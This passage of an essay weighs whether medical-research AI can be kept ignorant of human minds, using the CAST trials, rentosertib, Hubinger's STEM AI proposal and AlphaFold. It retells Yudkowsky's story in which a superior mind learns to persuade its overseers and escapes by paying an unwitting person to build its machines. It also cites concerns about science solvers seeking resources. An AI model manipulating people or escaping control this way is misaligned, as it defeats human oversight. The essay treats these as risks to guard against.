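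An AI scored only on heartbeats would have chosen flecainide and put the placebo last. Adding a penalty for side effects would not have changed the choice, because patients on flecainide and encainide had fewer adverse effects than those on the placebo.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987, and this time the researchers counted deaths. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how they recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and tried each on encainide, flecainide or moricizine. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were randomly assigned the drug or a placebo. The researchers soon stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) summarised the complete figures for those two drugs, after patients had been followed for an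 average of ten months.

| Report | Deaths on encainide or flecainide | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, 1989 | 56 of 730 patients (7.7%) | 22 of 725 patients (3.0%) |
| Final, 1991 | 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) | 26 of 743 patients (3.5%) |

Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* puts the final figures at one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Of the 755 patients on a drug, 432 took encainide and 323 took flecainide. All of them had passed the heartbeat test before entering this part of the trial, so a system scored on heartbeats would have recorded the whole group as a success, including the 63 who died, and more heartbeat data would not have corrected that error.

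The researchers continued testing moricizine in a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the entry rules to attract patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems, who presumably had more to gain. Wiki Journal Club reports that they stopped this trial early too, because more patients died on the drug. Among the treatments that reached these trials, patients survived best on the placebo, even though it was the least effective at suppressing irregular heartbeats.

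The choice of objective was controversial even at the time. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) relies on a history by Bennett Holman. In Holman's account, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra heartbeats. Several researchers objected to counting extra beats, and some FDA members acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a benefit, but the conference accepted the measure anyway. Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who promoted the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. Leefmann assumes that Holman's account is correct and does not test it, so it is less certain than the death counts. If it is right, an isolated AI would have received only the number to reduce,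 with no sign that experts disagreed about it.

It is less clear that a model of humans would have saved anyone. Nobody doubted that patients wanted to live. The mistake was the biological assumption that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths, and a system that understood people very well could have made it too. Such a system might have noticed that its instructions didn't match its designers' purpose and asked for a trial that counted deaths. But the designers could have specified survival as the goal themselves, which would have required giving the system very little information about people. So although CAST is strong evidence that explicit objectives are fragile, it is only weak evidence that a medical AI needs to understand minds.

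Even the goal of survival has to be worded carefully. In a trial of another heart drug, amiodarone, patients with weakened hearts had 35% fewer deaths from irregular rhythms, but no fewer deaths overall. A system would recommend the drug only if it were scored on deaths from irregular rhythms instead of all deaths.

Surrogates may also have misled doctors about a breathing machine for people with both heart failure and sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops at night. *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* discusses the SERVE-HF trial, which linked the machine to more deaths from heart and circulatory disease. The evidence is more mixed than in CAST, since a separate registry of similar patients showed no increase in deaths among those who used the machine.

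### Turning needs into biological tasks

If people decide for themselves what they need and ask the AI only for a molecule that binds to a chosen protein, the task doesn't depend on knowledge of people, as Kumar and Garrabrant require, and the AI never has to learn what w is.

The approach works well when experts already know that acting on the protein helps, and when patients agree about what counts as help. A protein that a bacterium needs and human cells lack is a good target on both grounds. A laboratory can then measure binding directly, without a judge whom the system could learn to please. Shah expects that an AI without human models could only add some narrow power, such as a new technology, to plans that people come up with. He meant this as an objection to relying on such an AI to secure the world's future, but this division of labour is normal in drug research, where chemists often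 make molecules for targets that somebody else chose.

Doctors, patients and regulators remain responsible for everything else. They have to choose the disease and the protein, and decide how much risk is acceptable. If they choose the wrong protein, the AI will find an excellent molecule for it that doesn't treat the disease. Once the AI has answered, they have to run trials that measure the outcomes patients care about.

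The right protein may also depend on the patient. Flecainide blocks a channel that lets sodium into heart cells, in both healthy and scarred hearts. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths in CAST to scars and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide has a good safety record in people with rhythm disorders of the upper chambers but otherwise healthy hearts. Part of the evidence is a comparison in which 236 patients on flecainide and 154 patients from a research clinic had similar survival over six years. The groups were small, and the patients weren't randomly assigned. Still, a specification that mentions only the channel omits the difference between a patient the drug helps and one it may kill. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have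 also made the opposite mistake, extending the warning from CAST to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover.

Rules about molecules can also exclude good drugs. Drug developers check whether a new compound blocks a certain potassium current in the heart and lengthens the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle, because many drugs that do so cause torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Amiodarone lengthens the interval but rarely causes torsades, possibly because it also acts on other currents. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* concludes that current guidelines might have kept amiodarone, one of the safest drugs of its kind, off the market if it had not already been in use.

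Dronedarone suggests that a longer specification covering several channels would not always be enough. Like amiodarone, the drug acts on several channels, but it has fewer effects outside the heart, and it did well in early trials. Later trials in patients with heart failure or a permanent rhythm disorder linked it to worse heart failure and more deaths. Experts knew which channels the drug affected, but they still needed the trials to find out whom it would harm.

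For some illnesses, no biological measurement can substitute for what patients need. People with chronic back pain want to hurt less, and researchers find out whether a drug has worked mainly by asking them. Researchers can ask an isolated AI for a molecule that blocks a protein they believe carries pain signals, but even if the molecule blocks it perfectly, patients may report no relief. To improve on that result, the AI would need the patients' reports, which are data about minds as well as bodies.

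## What medical research must know about human bodies

A system that designs painkillers will eventually need to know what patients report, but much of drug research happens before any patient takes the drug. At those early stages, the system mostly needs to know biology. Insilico Medicine, for instance, has already used AI to choose a protein to block in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the lung disease in the earlier example, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the work up to the first tests in people. The company did not isolate its software, so the software also received some information that strict isolation would have kept out.

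### From a protein to a pill

Drug research usually starts with a target, most often a protein that helps to drive the disease. Ren and colleagues gave their software molecular data, such as gene activity, from the tissue of patients with a disease that scars the lungs. The software ranked an enzyme called TNIK first among possible targets. TNIK is involved in several signalling pathways behind scarring, but researchers had not studied it as a target in this disease. Chemistry alone could not have led them to TNIK, because the enzyme's structure does not show that some kinds of cell make more of it in scarred lungs than in healthy ones.

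The software also used scientific papers, grant applications and records of clinical trials. To check its predictions, the researchers trained models on data from before a certain date and tested whether they picked the targets that drug companies later turned to. This rewards a model for predicting what companies will do, which may differ from what will help patients. The software had therefore taken in some knowledge of human behaviour at a stage that looks like pure biology. A group that wanted stricter isolation could drop the text and rank proteins on tissue data alone, though the ranking might be worse.

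Designing the molecule comes closest to needing only chemistry. The software used published crystal structures of TNIK to propose molecules that would fit the pocket where the enzyme normally binds ATP, the cell's fuel. The first series bound tightly, but the leading compounds dissolved poorly, broke down quickly in extracts of human and mouse liver, and blocked enzymes that the liver uses to process drugs. TNIK's structure contains no information about the liver, so the chemists needed those tests to improve the design. The final compound, now called rentosertib, went through mouse and rat studies and then a safety trial in 78 healthy people.

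The next trial enrolled 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. The patients took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo, and the rare side effects included liver toxicity and diarrhoea, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026). The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) reports that it rose by 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The result is promising but far from conclusive, because each group had only about 18 patients.

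Even this measurement depends on what patients value. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI and generative chemistry* (2026) compares the gain with a "minimal clinically important difference" of about 80 mL, roughly the smallest change that matters to a patient. Lung data can't supply such a threshold. The dose raises a similar problem. Two of the groups took the same daily amount on different schedules, and blood tests can show which schedule keeps drug levels steadier, but not how many people will forget a second daily pill.

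| Stage | Chemistry | Data on human bodies | Knowledge of minds and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Whether a molecule could reach and block the protein | Essential: diseased and healthy tissue | None, unless the system learns from papers and grants |
| Designing a molecule | Most of the work | The structure of the human protein | None |
| Predicting toxicity | Warning signs in the structure | Essential: human liver, heart and immune cells | Needed for harms that patients must report, such as nausea or low mood |
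| Setting a dose | How well the compound dissolves | Essential: absorption, breakdown and differences between patients | Whether people will keep to the schedule |
| Running trials | Making a consistent product | Essential: measurements before and after treatment | Consent, expectations, dropping out and reported symptoms |
| Treating patients | Very little | Other illnesses, other drugs, age | What the patient wants and will actually do |

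People can handle much of the last column themselves. A doctor can explain a trial and ask for consent without involving the system, and researchers can choose a once-a-day pill without telling the system why. The column on bodies is harder to do without, and from the third stage onwards it includes facts that may be unknown until people have taken the drug.

### Why animal data are not enough

The record of animal research suggests that an AI would do medical research badly if a cautious designer limited it to general biology, with plenty of data on cells and mice but very little on humans. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) draws on 122 systematic reviews to examine 281 treatments that researchers had first tested in animals more than ten years earlier. Half had reached some kind of human study and 40% a randomised trial, but regulators had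 approved only 5%.

The same analysis reports a "concordance" of 86% between animal and human results. This is a ratio that compares how often human studies of a treatment were positive with how often animal studies were, not the share of treatments that work in animals and also work in people. Among treatments with at least five animal studies, the share of positive results fell as the tests became more careful, from 79% in animal studies to 62% in human studies and 50% in randomised trials.

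Ineichen and colleagues suspect that poor experiments explain much of this, since many animal studies and early human trials lacked proper randomisation or blinding. Better mouse experiments would help with that, but other gaps come from how patients live and fall ill. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other diseases. In cardiac arrest studies, animals received the drug after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, had a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry, so the animal studies did not detect it.

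The 5% is uncertain, because reviews of this kind may favour fields where some treatments have already succeeded. A newer review of a narrower field gives a similarly low figure. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies of acute injuries in rodents and other small animals, and found that 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drugs with enough information on what happened next, 3 (3.6%) became the first of their kind approved for the injury they were meant to treat. The 3.6% and the 5% aren't directly comparable, because all 83 drugs came from work that had already led to trials, while Ineichen and colleagues also counted treatments that never reached human trials.

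Most drugs that reach human trials still fail. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. Applied to 1,000 drugs starting Phase I, those rates give the following results.

| Step | Share that passes | Drugs left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety and dose | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II, usually the first serious test of benefit | 28.0% | 132 |
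| Phase III, large trials | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

Respiratory drugs did worst, with only 4.5% reaching the market. The success rate is lowest in Phase II, when researchers find out whether acting on the target helps patients. Even an excellent molecule is likely to fail at this stage if it targets the wrong protein.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that AI-assisted drugs from small companies passed Phase I 75% of the time, well above the rate for comparable drugs, but did no better than their peers in Phase II. Most of these companies used AI to design a molecule for a target they already knew. The group is small, but we would expect this pattern if AI had improved the chemistry more than the understanding of disease.

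### The FDA's turn to human cells

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it wanted to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. Its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* gives ethical and financial reasons, including a cost of up to $50,000 per monkey, but much of the case is scientific. More than 90% of drugs that appear safe and effective in animals never receive approval, and animals differ from people in basic physiology. Animals often have immune reactions to human antibodies, which confuse the results and don't predict how people will react.

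The 90% failure rate overstates the shortcomings of animal tests. The FDA attributes these failures mainly to problems with safety or effectiveness, but Chancellor names poor market prospects, which no animal test could have predicted, as another leading reason companies abandon drugs.

Monkeys had tolerated up to 500 times the planned human dose of TGN1412, an antibody for autoimmune disease and leukaemia. But when six healthy volunteers received it in 2006, all six had a massive immune reaction within minutes that led to organ failure. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) explains that the antibody's target, a protein called CD28, works differently in humans and monkeys. Even with flawless monkey data, an AI system would have predicted that the drug was safe for humans.

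The FDA wants companies to replace animals with human cells and computer models. One example is the Liver-Chip, a device that keeps several types of human liver cell alive under flowing fluid. In a validation study, it identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers. That figure covers only harmful drugs, and a test that flagged every drug as harmful would score 100%, so the rate of false alarms matters too. The FDA also says that tests on human blood and immune cells predict reactions like the one to TGN1412, but the title of a paper it cites (Vessillier et al., 2015) says that whole-blood tests predicted that reaction poorly.

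This change in testing is useful for an isolated AI even if the methods are imperfect. Liver cells on a chip provide data on human bodies without a patient describing symptoms or a doctor deciding what to write down. A system could learn a lot of toxicology from that data while learning almost nothing about how to persuade people.

### Where body and mind overlap

Cells on a chip can't feel pain or become depressed. Researchers judge treatments for depression and chronic pain mostly by what patients tell them. A brain scan or blood test might one day predict what patients would say, but only after researchers had compared its results with reports from many patients. An AI system that learns to improve these reports is learning what makes people say they feel better.

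Patients who take a placebo may improve because they expect to, or because the illness was fading anyway. Researchers can account for this without a theory of expectation. They assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so that both groups have similar expectations, and give the AI only the difference in outcomes between the groups. This works less well when side effects reveal to patients which pill they are taking.

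Adherence, meaning whether patients take a treatment as prescribed, can change which drug is better. Suppose one drug helps 60% of those who keep taking it, but only half do, while another helps 45% of those who keep taking it, and 80% do. If those who stop get no benefit, the first drug helps 30% of patients and the second helps 36%. An AI system can calculate this from the four percentages without information about why patients stop. It would need more information to design a drug that patients are less likely to stop taking.

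People can handle consent entirely themselves, unless they ask the system to write the explanation that patients read before agreeing. The system's success then depends partly on how patients react to what it writes.

Mental illness is the best-measured case of the overlap. Of the 16 treatments for mental disorders in Ineichen and colleagues' data, half reached a human study and regulators approved none. The ratio of positive human results to positive animal results was 0.60, the lowest of any group of diseases, compared with 0.99 for neurological diseases. The obvious explanation is that researchers can't ask a mouse whether it feels hopeless, so they have to rely on its behaviour.

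These numbers are weaker than they look, however. If every treatment had the average 5% chance of approval, the chance that all 16 would fail is

0.95^16 ≈ 0.44

so zero approvals is close to what one would expect from a coin toss. The ratio of 0.60 comes from only seven treatments and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.97. Circulatory diseases, including stroke, are plainly diseases of the body, and only 1% of 166 treatments for them won approval.

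It is doubtful that psychiatric drugs fail more often than other drugs. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* gives them a 24% success rate in Phase II between 2006 and 2015, the lowest of 14 disease areas. But in Chancellor's later data, 8.8% of psychiatric drugs that entered trials reached the market, which is above the average for all drugs. The difference that matters for isolating an AI is that researchers can't judge psychiatric drugs without data on what people feel and say.

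### Inferring biology from very little data

Designers could withhold data on humans if a very capable system could work out the missing biology itself. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a superior mind could learn a great deal from very little. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have a grid of 4,194,304 bits, and ten years later another one arrives. From these still images they deduce the physics of the senders' universe and find that their own is a simulation inside it.

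The humans then guess how the senders evolved and how they think, and plan how to talk their way out. Learning about the senders and persuading them to grant internet access takes thirty minutes of the senders' time. The humans read some of the senders' physics papers, solve the equivalent of protein folding and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix the vials that start their machines. The whole process takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion years for the humans.

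Yudkowsky argues that people make very poor use of the evidence they have. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite explanation.

The blogger titotal took up this claim in 2023. Sceptics object that countless theories fit three frames of an apple, including Newton's law, which takes far fewer symbols than relativity. Defenders reply that a simulation of relativity might need fewer than 500 lines of code if computing power were unlimited, while even a few images can hold megabytes of data. Both sides accept that the basic laws of physics are short, which is why anyone might hope to guess them from images of an apple.

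Human biology takes much longer to describe. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it carries at most 2 bits. That makes about 6 billion bits at most, which would take about 190 years to send at the speed of the flickering stars. The actual information content is lower because the genome contains repeated sequences, and a drug designer doesn't need all of it. But much of the rest is the result of evolutionary accidents, and the laws of physics don't determine which accidents happened. For example, CD28 works differently in monkeys and people, though both obey the same physics.

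The most important limit here, which the essay itself states, is that a bit uncorrelated with a fact gives no information about it. A superintelligence with perfect data on laboratory mice might work out that people probably carry viruses that mice lack. It would find it much harder to work out which one makes natalizumab dangerous. It could list candidates, but someone would have to run experiments to choose between them.

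### The inference dilemma

A system powerful enough to reconstruct human biology from fragments could probably reconstruct much of human psychology too. A less powerful system can't fill the gaps in its knowledge of biology, and its drugs will fail as drugs that have only worked in mice do. Withholding data on humans therefore seems a bad trade-off in both cases. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans learn to persuade their captors before they solve protein folding, an order of events that is even worse for medicine.

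However, the story makes psychology easier to learn than it might be. The senders appear in their own pictures, moving objects around and making signs to teach the word "rock". These pictures reveal much more about the senders' minds than an apple or a protein would. A system that had received only protein structures would have far weaker clues, such as which proteins people chose to study.

The dilemma also assumes that the system must infer human biology. Its makers could instead give it large amounts of data on human tissue, proteins and liver cells, and leave out what patients and doctors say. The system would then need only enough power to learn from rich, direct evidence about bodies. Learning about minds from the same data should be much harder, because the data would contain only very faint traces of them.

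This escape depends on how efficiently the AI learns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each record carries 1,000 bits about the body and 0.01 bits about how people think, and that no record repeats another. A million records then contain a billion bits about bodies and 10,000 about minds. An AI that learns with ordinary efficiency would probably miss nearly all of the 10,000, because such a faint signal is hard to tell from noise. An AI near the theoretical limit of efficiency could use all of them, and nobody knows how many it would need to manipulate a person.

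This solution therefore requires data with few traces of human thought and a system that makes only moderate use of evidence. Researchers could test for both by training a model on biological data alone and checking whether it predicts human judgements any better than chance. If it didn't, that would be little evidence that a much more capable system trained on the same data would also fail. Shah also expected that, at that higher level of capability, an AI's ignorance of people would stop protecting anyone.

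An AI that never saw what patients say would not help much with depression. Developers can remove the doctors' notes from a set of lung scans and still have most of what they need to study scarring, but if they remove what patients say from the records of an antidepressant trial, they can't tell whether the drug worked.

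## Systems trained only on scientific data

The simplest way to keep a system from seeing what patients say is to train it on no human writing. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020) describes such a design, called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it considers nothing else. The aim is to keep the system from modelling humans, for the reasons Kumar and Garrabrant gave.

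### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger judges every proposal on two criteria for safety and two for usefulness. He thinks a proposal has to do well on both kinds, because building nothing would be perfectly safe but would help nobody.

A training objective is outer aligned if people would like a system that fully pursued it. STEM AI's objective probably isn't. Hubinger expects that the best possible solver of scientific problems would have goals that put it in conflict with people, such as acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any problem.

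Inner alignment is about whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. Hubinger hopes that a model which never considers anything outside science will never arrive at dangerous plans, which would make up for the poor result on outer alignment. But such a model could still create other models, and those might consider anything. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for the best plan, or they could make sure that any such search ignores the later consequences of its answers. Hubinger thinks both would be easier if the system did not model humans, since a system that models agents may be more likely to become one.

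A model that is banned from searching internally can still help design drugs. It can predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, while an ordinary program that people wrote and can read goes through the candidates and keeps the best.

Training competitiveness is about cost, specifically whether a leading team could pay to train the system without losing its lead. Hubinger thought this depended on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. He pointed to progress in theorem proving and protein folding but didn't know how far it would continue.

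Performance competitiveness is how useful a restricted system is compared with the unrestricted systems that could be built instead. Hubinger considers it one of the biggest obstacles to STEM AI, since a system that does only science can't do most of what people want from advanced AI. However, he thinks solving some purely scientific problems could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and that the benefits could include cures for major illnesses. People who want AI mainly for those benefits might find STEM AI an acceptable substitute.

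STEM AI can't help align other AIs, because aligning a system with people requires thinking about them, and STEM AI is safe because it doesn't think about people. Hubinger says this limitation sets it apart from every other proposal on his list. He worries that it could produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build but no easier to make safe. Developers might reduce the danger by using it to develop technologies that could help with alignment, such as copying a human brain in software, but he is unsure whether that would work.

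This objection is stronger for some sciences than for others. A system that designs better computer chips would directly speed up AI development, while one that designs a drug for scarred lungs would not. A hospital that wants the drug doesn't need its software to do alignment research as well.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the nearest thing to STEM AI that anyone has built for biology. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines which drugs can bind to it. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), by John Jumper and colleagues, explains how the system makes its predictions.

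The user supplies the protein's sequence, a string of letters that each stand for one of 20 amino acids. AlphaFold searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up. Positions that change together are a clue to the protein's shape. Suppose one position usually holds a small amino acid and another a large one, but in some species the sizes are swapped. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one would leave a gap or make them collide.

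A neural network then works on two tables, one holding the aligned sequences and the other an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. It passes information back and forth between them in 48 rounds. Part of this process pushes the pair entries towards distances that are possible in space, since if position A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. The last part of the network turns the tables into three-dimensional coordinates, and the system feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. The system outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens, with a confidence score for each amino acid.

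DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, and then on some of AlphaFold's own confident predictions. In 2020, DeepMind entered it in a blind competition that tested predictions against unpublished structures. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 angstroms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 angstroms), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The competition was the kind of independent audit Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, because entrants had to match a physical structure and could gain nothing by pleasing the organisers.

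AlphaFold has some knowledge of human bodies because its data include human proteins. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues applied it to 98.5% of human proteins and got confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in them. The data contain almost nothing about what people say, think or decide, so AlphaFold has essentially no knowledge of minds.

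The original AlphaFold predicted only the structures of proteins, which limited its use for drugs. AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues described in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most medicines. It starts from a random cloud of atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. It placed a small molecule within 2 angstroms of its true position in about three-quarters of the cases in a standard test. Boltz-2, a 2025 system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the drug company Recursion, also estimates how strongly the molecule binds. Its developers report that it comes close to the accuracy of slow physical simulations with a thousandth of the computation. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug design, announced a private successor and claimed that the new system was more than twice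 as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on molecules and proteins unlike those in the training data.

AlphaFold shows that a system can do first-rate scientific work without modeling humans, but it is much narrower than what Hubinger proposed. It can't identify which protein drives a disease, predict whether a compound will damage the liver, or choose the next experiment.

### How far rentosertib has got

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test of what AI can do for patients, because AI helped choose its target as well as design the molecule. The company went from target discovery to a candidate for animal testing in about 18 months. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the company finished the drug's first tests in people within 30 months of starting work.

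The 71-patient trial of rentosertib was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients also stayed on their usual medicines. The trial therefore tested what rentosertib adds to existing treatment. Its main purpose was to check safety.

| Group | Patients | Any adverse event | Patients with a serious adverse event |
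|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The investigators concluded that the drug was safe and well tolerated, but serious adverse events were most common in the group with the best lung function, affecting 7 of 18 patients compared with 3 of 17 on the placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 15% of the time, so the gap could easily mean nothing. It is still a reason to monitor the liver in the next trial, because liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the adverse events that most often led patients to stop treatment.

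The benefit is uncertain for the same reason. The 98.4 mL gain in the 60 mg group has a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL, and the 20.3 mL loss in the placebo group has one of −116.1 to 75.6 mL. A patient deciding whether to take the drug needs to know the difference between the groups, which is

98.4 − (−20.3) = 118.7 mL

The two intervals extend about 87.5 mL and 95.9 mL on either side of their averages. Since the groups are independent, the margin for the difference is roughly

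√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

which gives a range of about −11 to 249 mL. A formal analysis might narrow this a little, but the trial can't rule out that the drug does nothing for lung function, or that it does a great deal.

The investigators also asked patients about their quality of life and called the results "largely inconclusive", although patients in the 60 mg group reported some improvement in their coughing. For this disease, then, the software's designers can use a physical measurement even though the patients' own reports are unclear.

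Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a Phase III trial, which the company describes as the world's first for a drug that generative AI helped to create. It plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Both the number of patients and the length of treatment are more than four times those of the previous trial. The main outcome is the yearly rate of decline in lung capacity, and the researchers will also record how long patients go before their disease worsens. No regulator has approved the drug yet. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of this trial if all goes well.

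Insilico Medicine is also developing an inhaled form of rentosertib, meant to deliver more of the drug to the lungs and less to the rest of the body. *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators have allowed a first trial of this form. It was the company's 13th AI-driven programme to get permission for human trials, though such permission is not evidence of benefit.

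### What the software learned from people

Only one part of rentosertib's development, the design of the molecule, fits Hubinger's description of STEM AI. The software that chose TNIK drew on papers, grant applications and trial records as well as patients' tissue, and it included generative pretrained transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

Some of the software's instructions were also about people, though less obviously. Ren and colleagues set it to consider only certain families of proteins and to prefer new targets. TNIK came first partly because nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. Novelty depends on what researchers have already done, which tissue samples can't show. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, a 2024 review, links the novelty filter to finding something the company could patent.

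A stricter design could handle this without giving the system any text. People could take a ranking based on tissue data alone and remove the proteins that other companies were already working on, without telling the system why. Nobody can tell from the published work whether TNIK would still have ranked near the top, because the final ranking combined many scores.

Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that connected TNIK with several of the signalling pathways behind scarring, so the lead investigator of the new trial went too far in saying that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis". The software found a promising gap in what people had written, which is useful, but it relied on what they had already written about related subjects.

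Insilico Medicine also uses AI for clinical trials. *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) mentions a tool for predicting and improving trial outcomes. Such a tool has to account for which patients researchers recruit and what they decide to measure, so this stage is further from pure science than designing the molecule.

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* argues that rentosertib shows AI-assisted design can work for a well-characterised protein that mostly keeps one shape. Success with that protein, TNIK, is therefore weaker evidence that the approach would work for proteins that move between several shapes, even if the system has perfect data on each atom in one of those shapes.

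### Language models in the laboratory

While companies were building specialised tools for drug design, general language models became good enough to do much of the work around them. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a version of its service for biologists. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports the company's claim that Claude scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, against 0.79 for humans. The service connects Claude to laboratory notebooks, libraries of papers and software for analysing single cells. Anthropic also said that the drug company Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the time it spends on clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

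These figures come from the seller, and someone still has to check a quick draft. But AlphaFold could never do these tasks, because following a protocol or writing up a trial requires understanding instructions that people wrote for other people.

Anthropic made a much larger claim on 23 September 2026, saying Claude had found a new enzyme system. Its biologists asked the model to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents, copies of Claude working on their own, searched for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the agents narrowed these to 3,500 and then to 20. Anthropic estimates that an experienced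 scientist would need weeks or months for the same analysis.

One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside two genes from viruses that infect bacteria, one for an unusual reverse transcriptase and the other for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments, and Anthropic says the early results suggest that the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is.

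Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, described the results as interesting and preliminary, and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. The company has published the work only as a preprint, without peer review. The work is at the earliest stage of drug research, before anyone has identified a disease to target.

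### The dispute over credit

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had used Claude for three of those years to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. Anthropic named the repeats and the unknown protein as Claude's main contribution. Mestre says his group found both more than a year ago, and he is concerned that Anthropic may have used the group's conversations with Claude to train later models.

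Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and that Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, also acknowledged that a Stanford University team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

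These statements could all be true. Mestre's group may have found the system first and not published it, and Claude may have found it again without their help. If so, Mestre deserves credit for priority, and Anthropic still has evidence that its model can make a discovery. If some of his findings did reach the model, the search is much weaker evidence of its ability.

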